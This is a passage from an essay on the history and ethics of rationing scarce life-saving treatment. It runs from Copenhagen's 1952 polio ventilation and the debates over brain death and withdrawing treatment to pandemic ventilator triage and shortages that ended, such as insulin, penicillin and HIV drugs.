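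On 27 August Ibsen tried his method on Vivi Ebert, a twelve-year-old paralysed in all four limbs. Trubuhovich (2026), in *Resuscitation and the Origins of Intensive/Critical Care Medicine*, follows the attempt through the hospital's notes. A surgeon cut an opening in her windpipe and inserted a tube, through which Ibsen squeezed air from a rubber bag. She fought him and lost consciousness, and the doctors who had come to watch began to leave. He then sedated her, and her lungs filled with air. That afternoon the staff moved her to a chest respirator and she got worse, then recovered when Ibsen went back to the bag. The same thing happened in the evening, which made her case better evidence than a single recovery would have been.

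The hospital adopted the method at once for its worst cases.

| Admitted | Patients | Died | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July – 25 August | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| 26 August – 5 October | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| 6 October – 19 December | 150 | 46 | 31% |
| 20 December – 2 March | 18 | 2 | 11% |

The last figure, often quoted in accounts of the epidemic, rests on eighteen patients. If the 318 people admitted from 26 August onwards had died at the earlier rate, about 276 of them would have died, whereas 118 did. The earlier group was small and may have been unusually ill, so the number saved could be lower than this comparison suggests. Still, the death rate fell to 50 per cent among the next fifty patients, which is hard to attribute to luck or a milder virus.

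At the peak, seventy patients needed someone to squeeze a bag for them day and night. With eight-hour shifts, that took 210 people a day, and the hospital was hiring about 200 medical students daily. Around 1,500 students worked a total of 165,000 hours. Treatment now depended on finding enough people to squeeze the bags, and Copenhagen could find them.

The students worked through the night with the lights off. In the morning some discovered that the patient they had been ventilating was dead.

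### From an epidemic to a kind of ward

Ibsen urged the hospital to bring these patients together, with their own nurses and a team of specialists. In 1953 he opened a ward for anyone whose breathing or circulation was failing, on the same principle, at another Copenhagen hospital. Similar units soon opened in Los Angeles and Baltimore. Vaccines ended most polio in rich countries, but intensive care kept growing because the same equipment could support people after major surgery, car crashes, overdoses and cardiac arrests.

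Some survivors needed a ventilator for the rest of their lives. In October 1953, twenty of the 318 patients still needed continuous ventilation. Vivi Ebert left hospital in 1959, still paralysed and sleeping on a ventilator. She married, and died of an infection at thirty-one.

In a 1974 radio interview, Ibsen said that morphine and comfort were kinder to some patients than continued treatment, and that he had taken people off ventilators when he thought their illness insurmountable. Critics accused him of murder, though nobody charged him. A year later he remarked that keeping a patient alive had once been the problem, but "today, it has become a problem to let him die."

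### When the brain has stopped and the heart has not

Before ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart stopped within minutes. Doctors did not need to ask which of these events was death. A ventilator can keep oxygen reaching the heart, which can then keep beating for days or longer after the brain has been destroyed.

In 1968 the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed that patients in irreversible coma be considered dead. Its chairman was Henry Beecher, the anaesthetist under whom Ibsen had trained in Boston. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, the committee's report, gives two reasons for a new definition of death. These patients' condition was a burden on them, their families, hospitals and people waiting for occupied beds, and outdated criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation.

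The committee's tests required that the patient not respond even to intense pain, have no reflexes, and make no effort to breathe during three minutes off the respirator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm brain death. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can imitate it, and repeat the tests at least a day later. They were then to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator, because under existing law they would otherwise be turning it off on a living person. The committee wanted doctors to make this decision and thought it wrong to force it on the family.

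If the patient is dead, nobody has a duty to keep her alive, so the conflict between her and the next patient disappears without any new beds. That is a legitimate solution only if she really is dead. The committee gave reasons why a new definition would be useful, but usefulness is no evidence that it is true. The Harvard Crimson reported that by 1971 philosophers and theologians were attacking the definition. The Harvard ethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette in 2018 that doctors could reliably tell that a patient would never wake up, but that it isn't obvious that someone in that state has died.

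The best-known defence of treating brain death as death came from an American presidential commission, which argued in 1981 that the brain makes the body work as a whole and that without it only a collection of organs remains. Critics reply that brain-dead bodies can digest food, heal wounds and carry a pregnancy for months. Doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death, and her body went through puberty before her heart stopped in 2018. Some neurologists think she had regained a little brain function and no longer met the criteria. Others accept that a brain-dead body can still work partly as a whole, but say that an organism that can neither breathe on its own nor be conscious has stopped doing what living things do.

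Other philosophers hold that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if other parts of the brain still function. This explains why brain death seems so important, but it would also classify some people who breathe unaided as dead, and few families would bury a relative who was still breathing. A third position keeps the traditional definition of death and allows people to choose in advance to donate organs once they are beyond recovery. This avoids redefining death but requires accepting that surgeons would sometimes cause it by removing organs.

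De Georgia writes in *History of brain death as death* that doctors throughout the world accept brain death, although many controversies about it remain unsettled. The definition matters most for organ donation, and less for switching off ventilators because courts later allowed doctors to do that for patients who were plainly alive.

### Karen Ann Quinlan

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two periods of about fifteen minutes. She never regained consciousness. She had sleep-wake cycles, blinked and cried out, so she was not brain dead by the Harvard criteria. Her doctors were sure she would never recover awareness and believed she couldn't live without her ventilator.

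Her devout Catholic parents decided after months of anguish that the machine should be switched off. Their church distinguished ordinary treatment, which a patient ought to accept, from extraordinary treatment, which she could refuse. Pope Pius XII had applied that distinction to hopeless cases in 1957. Her neurologist refused to switch off the machine, saying that medical standards forbade it, and the state's lawyers said that doing so would be homicide.

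The Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled unanimously for Karen Quinlan's father in *In Re Quinlan* (1976). The court held that her right to privacy included refusing treatment and that she kept this right after losing consciousness. Her father could exercise it for her if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness. The judges observed that the same respirator might be ordinary treatment for a patient who could recover and extraordinary for one who could not. More respirators would not have resolved the case, because nobody was arguing that another patient needed hers.

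Doctors gradually took her off the ventilator that spring, and she kept breathing. She lived for nine more years, fed through a tube her parents never asked to have removed. The experts had correctly predicted that she would not wake, but nearly all their other predictions were wrong.

The law professor Cantor, in *Marking the 40th Anniversary of In re Quinlan's Landmark Contribution*, recalls expecting the ruling, which established who could decide, to settle most such cases. He thought people would write down what they wanted and families and doctors would follow their instructions. But many people write nothing, or something too vague to show what they wanted. Relatives may hold on to an irrational hope or feel guilty about causing a death, and some doctors still resist.

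*End-of-life practices in Danish ICUs* reports that between 60 and 90 per cent of deaths in Western intensive care units now follow a decision to stop life-sustaining treatment, or not to start or increase it.

### Stopping and never starting

Many doctors feel that taking a patient off a ventilator is worse than never putting her on one. In *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019) argue that this feeling is usually a bias. They hold that if doctors may withhold a treatment, they may also withdraw it, all else being equal.

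In one hypothetical case, a baby called Paula is born after 23 weeks of pregnancy with a 40 per cent chance of survival. Her doctors would have let her die at birth if her parents had asked, but labour was too quick for them to consider it. A week later, her parents ask to stop treatment. Her chance of survival has not changed, but the doctors refuse. Yet if her breathing tube fell out by accident, the same doctors might feel free not to replace it.

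The philosopher Lars Ursin objects that stopping a treatment causes a death, whereas not starting one lets it happen. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that most legal systems treat both as omissions, and that doctors are responsible for the decision either way. Ursin also thinks doctors take on a special responsibility once they begin treating someone. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that doctors often have this responsibility already, as Paula's doctors did before they reached for the tube.

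Another justification for stopping treatment is that the doctor aims to spare the patient a burdensome treatment and foresees her death without seeking it. *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only* (Arima, 2025) defends this account against two critics. Baruch Brody objects that most people who stop treatment do intend the death, so the account would condemn many decisions that are clearly right. Daniel Sulmasy objects that escaping the burden is seldom a large enough good to outweigh a shortened life. Brody's objection has some force when a patient is unconscious and feels no burden, as with Quinlan.

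Doctors are divided, though partly because surveys ask them different questions. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, 89 per cent agreed that there was no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. In *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon*, 75 per cent said withdrawal was harder to carry out, citing reasons such as legal trouble, the family's reaction and a resemblance to euthanasia. A doctor could find withdrawal harder to carry out without thinking it ethically different.

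The equivalence view seems right about Paula. It also has a practical advantage, since a doctor who fears being unable to stop treatment may never start it for a patient whose prospects are doubtful. Israel's 2005 law shows how far people will go to keep the distinction between stopping treatment and not starting it. The law forbids doctors to interrupt continuous ventilation, but it allows for timers that would divide ventilation into periods, so that doctors could decline to begin the next period.

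### Babies at the edge of survival

Patrick Kennedy, the son of President John F. Kennedy, was born five and a half weeks early in 1963 and died of breathing trouble two days later. Nearly every baby born at that stage now survives. Small ventilators, steroid injections for mothers in premature labour and a substance that keeps the lungs from collapsing have lowered the limit of survival to about 22 weeks of a normal 40-week pregnancy.

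When a baby is born near the limit of viability, treatment might succeed but often fails or leaves the child severely disabled, and doctors usually ask the parents whether to try it. There is no such decision well below the limit, where no treatment works, and well above it doctors treat the baby even if the parents object. In 2006 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, placed the middle of this uncertain range at 23 weeks of gestation. It advised against resuscitation at 22 weeks unless the parents asked for it after a full discussion. In 2019 the British Association of Perinatal Medicine accepted that treatment could be appropriate from 22 weeks. Smith and colleagues (2023) found that after that, the share of babies born at 22 weeks in England and Wales who received care aimed at survival rose from about one in nine to more than one in three.

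The survival figures depend heavily on which babies doctors treat. Bell and colleagues (2022) followed births at nineteen American academic centres between 2013 and 2018. Of 549 babies born alive at 22 weeks, 60 (11 per cent) survived to go home. All 60 were among the 200 babies whom doctors had actively treated, so the survival rate among treated babies was 30 per cent. For treated babies born at 23 weeks, it was 56 per cent. Edwards and colleagues (2024) found that about 35 per cent of treated babies born at 22 weeks survived in a much larger group of American hospitals between 2020 and 2022.

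A hospital that never treats babies born at 22 weeks will never see one survive, and may take this as proof that treatment is pointless. Rysavy and colleagues (2015) found that differences in how often American hospitals treated babies born at 22 and 23 weeks explained most of the variation in survival between them. The higher survival rate among treated babies may still mislead parents, because doctors tend to treat the babies who look strongest.

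Among babies born at 22 weeks between 2006 and 2011, Rysavy and colleagues' results show that of every hundred treated, roughly 77 died, eight survived with severe impairment and fifteen survived without it. Among the children in the later study who were born before 27 weeks and assessed at about two, 8 per cent had moderate or severe cerebral palsy, 1.5 per cent were blind in both eyes, and half had been back in hospital.

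People disagree about what these numbers mean for a particular child. Saigal and colleagues (1999) asked doctors, nurses, parents and teenagers to rate imagined lives with various disabilities, and the doctors and nurses rated lives with the most severe disabilities lower than the parents and teenagers did. This difference is a reason for doctors not to decide alone, but the parents still have to judge whether a fifteen per cent chance of a good outcome justifies months of painful treatment for a child who will most likely die.

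Parents of a baby born at 25 weeks no longer face a dilemma, because doctors will treat the baby. Parents of a baby born at 22 weeks once had no decision to make, and the baby died. Babies born that early now have a real chance of survival, so their parents face an awful choice about whether to treat. The age at which this choice arises is already shifting earlier again, as a boy born in Iowa in 2024 after exactly 21 weeks survived.

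### Ventilators in the pandemic

In early 2020, intensive care doctors again faced the question of which patients should get a ventilator. Italy's society of intensive care doctors said in March that an age limit might become necessary. American states turned to plans they had already written for such an emergency. Alabama's plan listed severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator, and the state dropped the plan in April after disability groups complained.

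Many plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors score the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting from zero to four each, so the worst possible total is 24. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, patients with a score of seven or less had the highest priority for a ventilator, those with eight to eleven came next, and those above eleven would not get one during a shortage. Doctors would score everyone again after 48 and 120 hours and could remove the ventilator from a patient who wasn't improving.

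Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested the SOFA score on 675 American patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score 59 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Age alone gave 66 per cent. The score predicts death better across a whole hospital, where patients vary more, but under these plans doctors would have used it to choose among people who all needed a ventilator.

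SOFA's errors also differed by race. Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied more than 100,000 patients with sepsis or failing lungs who were treated at 27 hospitals before the pandemic. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In the researchers' simulation of a crisis plan, 9.4 per cent of all Black patients were wrongly excluded from the highest priority group. Part of the error came from the kidney points, which depend on creatinine, the blood test also used in the liver score. Long-standing kidney disease raises creatinine and is more common among Black Americans. Leaving out creatinine reduced the error.

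A better score could remove that kind of unfairness. But even a perfectly accurate score might show that people from poor districts were less likely to survive, because they had received worse care all their lives. A hospital that used it to save the most lives would add to the earlier injustice, and officials would have to decide how much that mattered.

New York never put its ventilator rules into force. Manufacturers built large numbers of extra ventilators, and in many places trained staff ran out before the machines did. Doctors in Zurich anticipated this shortage. In *Students Supporting Critical Care*, Wendel Garcia, Massarotto and colleagues (2020) took Copenhagen as a model, noting that 600 nurses and 250 students had made Ibsen's method possible. A modern ventilator replaces the person squeezing the bag, but someone still has to adjust the drugs, clear the tube and notice when the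 patient is getting worse.

In 2022 the German parliament banned doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. A patient with very little hope could then keep a machine while a new patient with good prospects died. The medical association in Bremen had opposed the ban because it would severely limit what doctors could do, according to its statement *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). The Constitutional Court struck down the triage law in an order published in November 2025 because it infringed doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025). The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, stresses that the court found only that the federal government lacked the power to make such a rule, not that the ban itself was wrong. The German states may now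 write their own rules.

Equivalence is harder to defend here than in Paula's case. If doctors can move ventilators at any time, every patient on one has to fear losing it to a new arrival, and disabled patients may have most to fear. A patient who never received a ventilator does not lose the security of expecting to keep it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest telling families at the start that a scarce treatment will continue only while the patient meets the criteria. Fixed review dates, like New York's, would at least limit the fear to certain days.

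### Awake on a machine with nowhere to go

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does the work of the lungs, and if necessary the heart, outside the body. A pump draws out the patient's blood, passes it through a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and returns it. Doctors call it a bridge because they expect to use it only until the organs recover or the patient receives a transplant or a long-term heart pump. Unlike most people on a ventilator in an emergency, some ECMO patients are fully awake.

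Truog, Thiagarajan and Harrison (2015) described a seventeen-year-old who was on ECMO waiting for new lungs when his doctors found an incurable cancer that ruled out a transplant. He was doing homework and keeping up with his friends, but he would die soon after anyone stopped the machine. The doctors could keep him in intensive care until a bleed, a clot or an infection killed him, or they could end a life that he was still enjoying. They decided to leave the machine running but not replace its oxygenator, the part that supplies the oxygen, and he died when that part failed.

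If a conscious patient values another month with his family, ECMO benefits him even when he can neither recover nor receive a transplant. Some doctors think it has no purpose at that point, but many dialysis patients are in the same position, and nobody stops their dialysis for that reason. Wilkinson and colleagues also make an exception for devices attached to the body to the principle that withdrawing treatment is ethically equivalent to withholding it. To remove a device from a patient who wants to keep it, doctors might have to hold him down or sedate him against his will, which is far worse than declining to implant it.

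The argument changes if another teenager with a good chance of recovery needs the same machine and nurses. The hospital must then choose between two patients, and it may have to give up the month that treatment could give him for the lifetime it could give her. If so, the hospital should tell him that this is the reason. Calling his treatment futile when the real reason is a shortage would deny him the chance to dispute either claim. It would also mislead the public, who might pay for another machine if they knew one was needed.

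Even with more than enough machines, he and his doctors would still have to decide how long to continue and which complications to treat. A mechanical lung he could wear at home would change that choice much more than extra ECMO beds would, because he could spend his remaining time outside intensive care. Like dialysis, it would also attract many long-term patients who would never be candidates today.

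## Comparison cases: shortages that ended

Dialysis, transplantation and intensive care are famous partly because their dilemmas lasted long enough for people to write about them. The Seattle committee chose patients for nine years, and doctors still have to choose who gets a donated kidney. When a shortage ends within months, philosophers have less to study and most people forget that anybody had to choose. Someone who knew only the famous cases would probably overestimate how often new treatments create lasting dilemmas. Several other treatments were just as scarce until manufacturers in rich countries made enough of them or cut the price.

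### Insulin

Before 1922, doctors could do little for a child with severe diabetes except delay death with a near-starvation diet. That January, Frederick Banting and his colleagues in Toronto began treating patients with insulin, a hormone they extracted from animal pancreases. Then they lost the ability to make it. Large batches failed, and so did the chemist James Collip's original small-scale method when he went back to it. Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *VII. Resurrections in Toronto* describes a "famine" from early March to mid-May. One patient died when the supply gave out, while others survived by returning to their diets.

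Banting's group decided who got the little insulin they could make. In late May most of it went to James Havens, a young man in Rochester, New York, whose doctor had pleaded for him eloquently. Over the summer they favoured the sickest. Banting suggested that five-year-old Ted Ryder come in September, but Ted's uncle, a physician, replied that the boy would be dead by then. Ted weighed 26 pounds when he received his first injection on 10 July. On the same day Banting refused Elizabeth Hughes, the fourteen-year-old daughter of the American Secretary of State, who was also close to starving to death. He accepted her five weeks later, when there was more insulin and perhaps after more pleading from her family.

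The drug company Eli Lilly joined the work at the end of May. In late July its president promised Banting 500 units a week, according to Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*. An average patient needed fifteen to twenty units a day, so this was enough for about four people. Chemists at Lilly and in St. Louis then found that insulin separates from the solution best at one particular acidity, which solved the production problem by the end of the year. By November 1923 the Toronto laboratory alone was making 250,000 units a week, or enough for roughly 2,000 patients. (Early units varied in strength, so the comparison is approximate.)

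According to a University of Toronto history, Canada already had a surplus of insulin in the spring of 1923, and the next constraint was a lack of doctors who knew how to use it. The university required manufacturers to share their patents, and its laboratory sold insulin at cost. Other places waited longer. Connected in Motion, a Canadian diabetes group, cites reports that one New York hospital received enough in 1923 for only 1 per cent of its cases. But by the end of that year, less than two years after the first injection, patients across North America and in many parts of Europe could get insulin.

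Poverty still keeps many people from getting insulin. The Access to Medicine Foundation (2025) estimates that type 1 diabetes caused 30,113 preventable deaths among people under nineteen in 2024, nearly 40 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Late diagnosis caused some of these deaths, so cheaper insulin alone would not have prevented them all. Half of the people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin don't get it, according to World Health Organization figures in UN News' *Insulin still out of reach for many 100 years after its discovery*. Even in some rich countries, patients stretch their doses because of the price. KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026) counts 29 American states, plus the District of Columbia, that limit what privately insured patients pay for insulin.

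### Penicillin

In February 1941, doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection that had started with a scratch. He improved within days, but the doctors ran out of the drug and he died. Britain's chemical industry was fully occupied with the war, so the Oxford scientists looked for manufacturers in the United States. The first patient there received penicillin in March 1942, and most of the early American supply went to the armed forces.

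Chester Keefer, a Boston physician who chaired a committee of the National Research Council, decided which civilians could have some of the rest. He approved only patients for whom other treatments had failed and whose disease penicillin was likely to cure. Families tried to get around him. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public* quotes a Baltimore woman who reminded President Roosevelt that she had given the country two sons and asked him for penicillin for her husband. In 1943 a New York newspaper editor persuaded an official to release some for a baby called Patricia, and a car with a police escort rushed it to her hospital. Time's *Rush on Penicillin* contrasts Patricia with Marie Barker, a nineteen-year-old who wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt but died without getting any, because doctors thought penicillin could not cure an infection that had reached her heart.

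Keefer's rule was easier to defend than the Seattle committee's methods because it depended on how much the drug would help a patient rather than on the patient's worth. But the shortage also distorted the medical evidence he relied on. In an early trial, penicillin failed in nearly all of seventeen patients with endocarditis, a bacterial infection of the heart that killed 97 per cent of its victims. The researchers stopped, partly because wounded soldiers needed the drug. In *Conquest of a Killer*, De Kruif (1945) describes how Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, then tried five times the usual dose together with a drug that slows clotting. His first seven patients recovered. De Kruif was writing for Reader's Digest and plainly admired Loewe, but *The Treatment of Subacute Bacterial Endocarditis with Penicillin*, by Bloomfield, Armstrong and Kirby, reports similar results at Stanford with large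 doses of penicillin alone. At least seven of the eleven patients there seemed free of infection weeks or months later.

The Stanford patients typically received about ten million units each, enough to treat ten people with severe blood poisoning or more than sixty with gonorrhoea at the doses Time gave in 1944. American factories made 21 billion units in 1943, enough to treat about 2,100 endocarditis patients if nobody else had received any. De Kruif estimated that the disease killed at least 10,000 people a year. In 1944 the factories made 1,663 billion units, and treating 10,000 endocarditis patients would have taken only 6 per cent of that. The National Research Council added the disease to its approved list that December. Nobody can say whether a larger dose would have saved Marie Barker, whose infection may have involved a different bacterium.

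Demand grew as well. Officials had predicted that supply would meet every need by the middle of 1944, but Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that researchers were finding new uses faster than new methods of production. Factories still met the demand by growing the mould in deep tanks instead of flasks and using a more productive strain, which came from a rotting melon in a Peoria market. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* dates the end of all restrictions to 15 March 1945, three years after the first American patient was treated. By 1949 the price of a dose had fallen from twenty dollars to less than ten cents.

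Penicillin now creates a different conflict between patients. Each use gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, so a doctor who prescribes it to someone who barely needs it may leave a later patient with a drug that no longer works. Making more penicillin does not help, and can make the problem worse by encouraging careless use.

### Iron lungs and the polio vaccine

American cities ran short of breathing machines before Copenhagen did. Maxwell (1986), in *The Iron Lung*, quotes a medical historian's description of epidemics in which three or four patients were waiting for one respirator. Doctors had to choose between the sickest patient, who might die anyway, and one with a better chance. Some took a patient out of the machine to make room for another in more critical condition.

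The shortage of iron lungs eased before there was a vaccine. Competition cut the price of a machine from $2,500 to $1,000 within two years of its introduction, and a national charity later kept a stock to lend to cities with epidemics. Better care also freed machines sooner. Of 500 patients who needed breathing support at a Los Angeles hospital, 73 per cent were managing without it within six months, and 13 per cent still needed any help after two years.

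Lewis Thomas used the iron lung as his standard example of a halfway technology and the polio vaccine as its opposite. Maxwell objects that newer ventilators, not the vaccine, replaced the iron lung in most industrial countries, and that they later saved people with many other conditions. Thomas (1986), in *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay*, conceded that the iron lung had saved lives and led to useful advances, but insisted that it only gave patients more time. The two men were describing different patients. The vaccine ended the competition for machines among people with polio, because hardly anyone caught it any more, but it did not help people who needed ventilators for other conditions.

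The vaccine was itself scarce at first. Polio had killed more than 1,300 Americans and crippled more than 18,000 in 1954, according to the Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Jonas Salk and Polio Vaccine*. When the government approved the vaccine in April 1955, there was far too little for every child. President Eisenhower endorsed a voluntary plan to give children aged five to nine two doses before anyone else received any. He argued that they were the most susceptible and that protecting them would also reduce the risk to everyone else. Most older children had to wait through another summer of closed swimming pools. The historical writer Roos notes that Canada's government had taken charge of production and distribution and had plenty of vaccine, so better planning could have prevented much of the American shortage.

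Supply caught up within about two years, but a conflict over risk remained. In 1955 one manufacturer's faulty vaccine batches gave some children the disease their parents were trying to prevent. Even with a much safer vaccine, a parent accepts a very small risk to a healthy child partly for the sake of other people's children.

### HIV drugs

In 1995 early trials suggested that protease inhibitors, which stop HIV from making working copies of itself, were much better than existing AIDS drugs. Dying patients who didn't qualify for a trial immediately asked for them. But the drugs were hard to make, and manufacturers feared running out. Alberto Avendano, who worked for an association of people with AIDS, suggested distributing them by lottery, and the drug company Roche and the American regulator agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported his view that nobody had rationed an AIDS drug this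 way before.

Roche at first offered its drug, saquinavir, free to 2,280 patients chosen by a draw. The organisers reserved 60 per cent of the places for people with very low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, according to Veeva's *A Study of Saquinavir Used Alone or in Combination*. The draw gave the sickest a better chance and ignored everybody's job and income, which is roughly what a critic of the Seattle committee might have proposed.

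An activist writing in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, called a lottery for life-saving drugs immoral. He pointed out that manufacturers had given three earlier AIDS drugs to between 12,000 and 32,000 people each before approval, whereas the three protease inhibitor lotteries had 4,000, 1,480 and 1,500 places. He thought companies had lost interest in providing drugs before approval because regulators now approved them so quickly. We can't tell from these numbers whether he was right, because protease inhibitors really were harder to make. If he was, Roche could have supplied more of its drug, and the objection should have been to the size of the supply, since the lottery was a fair way to divide it.

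The lotteries lasted less than a year. Regulators approved saquinavir in December 1995 and two stronger protease inhibitors within the next three months. Winning a lottery may have harmed some people. Treatment Action Group's *Roche Racks Up Millions In Early Saquinavir Sales* accuses Roche of selling saquinavir at a dose it knew was too low, and says some patients' HIV then became resistant to the stronger drugs as well.

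Price was the next obstacle. AIDS Treatment News' *Saquinavir (Invirase)* (1995) warned in the month the drug was approved that its cost might be prohibitive. Combinations of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 a year. Insurance and public programmes paid for most patients in rich countries, but millions of Africans died without treatment. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for about $350 a year. Campaigners, generic manufacturers and foreign aid brought treatment to around 30 million people by the early 2020s. The drugs don't cure HIV, so somebody has to keep paying for each person's treatment. When the American government froze foreign aid in early 2025, clinics in several countries closed or turned patients away, even though factories could still make the pills.

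### Hepatitis C drugs

Sofosbuvir, which American regulators approved in 2013, cures most people of hepatitis C in about twelve weeks when they take it with other drugs. The pill was not hard to mass-produce, but its manufacturer, Gilead, charged nearly $84,000 for a standard course. More than three million Americans had the infection, and treating three million of them at that price would have cost about $250 billion.

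Officials of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, made these choices, and each state runs the programme under its own rules. *Restrictions for Medicaid Reimbursement of Sofosbuvir* (Barua, Greenwald and colleagues, 2015) found reimbursement criteria for 42 states. Most of these states paid only for patients whose livers already had serious scarring. Many also had rules about drug and alcohol use or about which doctors could prescribe the treatment.

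Treating the sickest first makes sense when a drug is physically scarce, but with hepatitis C it meant telling people with a curable infection to come back when it had damaged them more, and some would infect others while they waited. In Tetlock's terms, officials faced a taboo tradeoff between a patient's health and a budget, though they could present it as a tragic tradeoff between patients by pointing to others whose care the money would buy. Harvard Law School's *National study finds life-threatening barriers in access to breakthrough hepatitis C drugs* argues that federal law required Medicaid to cover the treatment.

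Rival drugs and lawsuits changed this over the following years. By 2017 a competing cure had a list price of about $26,000, and most states gradually dropped the requirement for liver damage. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, negotiated a far lower price, switched to locally made generics, and treated more than four million people. Its success is good evidence that price was the main thing limiting treatment in America. Egypt also tested most of its adults, which added many patients who hadn't known they were ill. Unlike people on dialysis, they needed no more treatment after finishing their pills, unless they caught the virus again.

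### COVID-19 vaccines

In December 2020 governments had to decide who would get the first Covid vaccines. American officials started with health workers and people in nursing homes, while Britain set priority mostly by age. Britain also extended the gap between doses to as long as twelve weeks so that more people could get a first dose sooner. By late April 2021 every American adult was eligible, and within a few months the country had more doses than people willing to take them.

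In low-income countries, the shortage had barely begun to ease by the end of 2021. Fewer than one in ten people there had received a dose of COVID-19 vaccine, while rich countries were giving third doses to adults at little risk. A first dose for an elderly nurse in Malawi would have done more good than a third for a healthy thirty-year-old in Boston. But no committee compared the two, because each government was buying for its own citizens.

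In 2022 vaccine supply overtook demand worldwide. Some donated vaccines had arrived too close to expiry for health workers to use them in time. Staff, refrigeration and public trust became the main limits on vaccination. In rich countries the argument moved to whether employers and governments could require vaccination. Plentiful supply had made that conflict possible, since it is unreasonable to require a vaccine that people can't get.

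### Does it matter whether a treatment cures?

The table adds dialysis and kidney transplants for comparison. The last column refers to rich countries only.

| Treatment | Binding constraint at first | Cures, prevents or sustains? | Can factories make the scarce input? | New claimants | How long the choice lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | A reliable production method | Sustains | Yes | Patients who would have died | Under 2 years |
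| Penicillin | Factory output | Cures | Yes | People with newly treatable infections | About 3 years |
| Iron lung | Machines and skilled nurses | Sustains, usually for weeks or months | Machines only | People without polio | About 25 years, during epidemics |
| Polio vaccine | Factory output | Prevents | Yes | Older children and adults | About 2 years |
| HIV protease inhibitors | Factory output | Sustains | Yes | Patients who would have died | Under 1 year |
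| Hepatitis C drugs | Price | Cures | Yes | People found by screening | Several years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Factory output | Prevents | Yes | People due for boosters | Under 1 year |
| Dialysis (US) | Money and places | Sustains | Machines only | Older and sicker patients | About 10 years |
| Kidney transplant | Donated kidneys | Sustains | Not yet | Older and sicker patients | Continues |

If halfway technologies caused lasting shortages, treatments that sustain patients without curing them should have stayed scarce. Kidney transplants did, but insulin and HIV drugs are exceptions. Insulin doesn't cure diabetes, and most patients with type 1 need it for life, yet doctors in rich countries stopped having to choose between patients almost as quickly as they did with vaccines. Thomas can't count insulin as a real solution to diabetes, since in 1986 he still listed diabetes among the illnesses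 that lacked one.

The number of people on insulin grew as patients survived, as the number on dialysis did. But each additional dialysis patient needed another place at a machine, while each additional diabetic needed only a little more insulin, which patients could inject at home. The insulin was extracted from slaughterhouse waste and later made by engineered bacteria. Maxwell, who lists insulin among the "so-called halfway technologies", argues that these technologies can be cheap for each patient and become costly only with certain diseases or groups of people.

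Hepatitis C only partly supports Thomas's expectation that real cures would be relatively inexpensive. Sofosbuvir was cheap to make, but a patent let Gilead charge far more than the drug cost to produce.

Whether factories could make the scarce input explains the table better. Where they could, rich countries stopped having to choose between patients within a few years. Such choices lasted longest where treatment depended on donated organs or skilled staff. Even so, Thomas's distinction helps to predict which shortages can return. If production stopped, people who depend on insulin would be harmed, but patients whom penicillin had already cured would not. In July 2026, Hayba's *Common insulin pen faces supply issues amid rising demand* reported that some patients in North Carolina were struggling to refill their prescriptions. That November, the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Pharma firms'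 focus on weight-loss drugs could put insulin supply at risk* relayed a warning that the growth of one treatment could reduce the supply of another.

### Few cases, and chosen by hand

Insulin and penicillin were chosen as cases because their shortages ended, so they show that greater capability can remove a tragic choice between patients, but not how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would have to list every life-saving treatment from some period before checking what became of each one. The apparent link between manufacturing and short shortages is suspect for the same reason, because nobody searched equally hard for manufactured treatments that stayed scarce. Gene therapies may turn out to be an example. Factories can make them, but some cost more than $2 million a dose, and in 2020 Novartis used a lottery to give free doses of one to infants in countries that had not yet approved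 it.

The entries in the table also involve judgement. Someone who counted antibiotic resistance as a form of scarcity could say that the penicillin shortage never fully ended. Every date in the last column would be later, or missing, if the table described poor countries. Doctors in Toronto had a surplus of insulin in 1923, but a century later some parents in sub-Saharan Africa still have to choose between buying insulin for one child and feeding the others.

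## Natural experiments: what happens when capacity changes

Case histories record what followed when capacity grew, but not what would have happened otherwise. Dialysis in America, for example, was already spreading quickly before Medicare began paying for it. Comparing treated patients with those refused treatment doesn't solve the problem, because doctors tend to refuse the people they expect to do badly.

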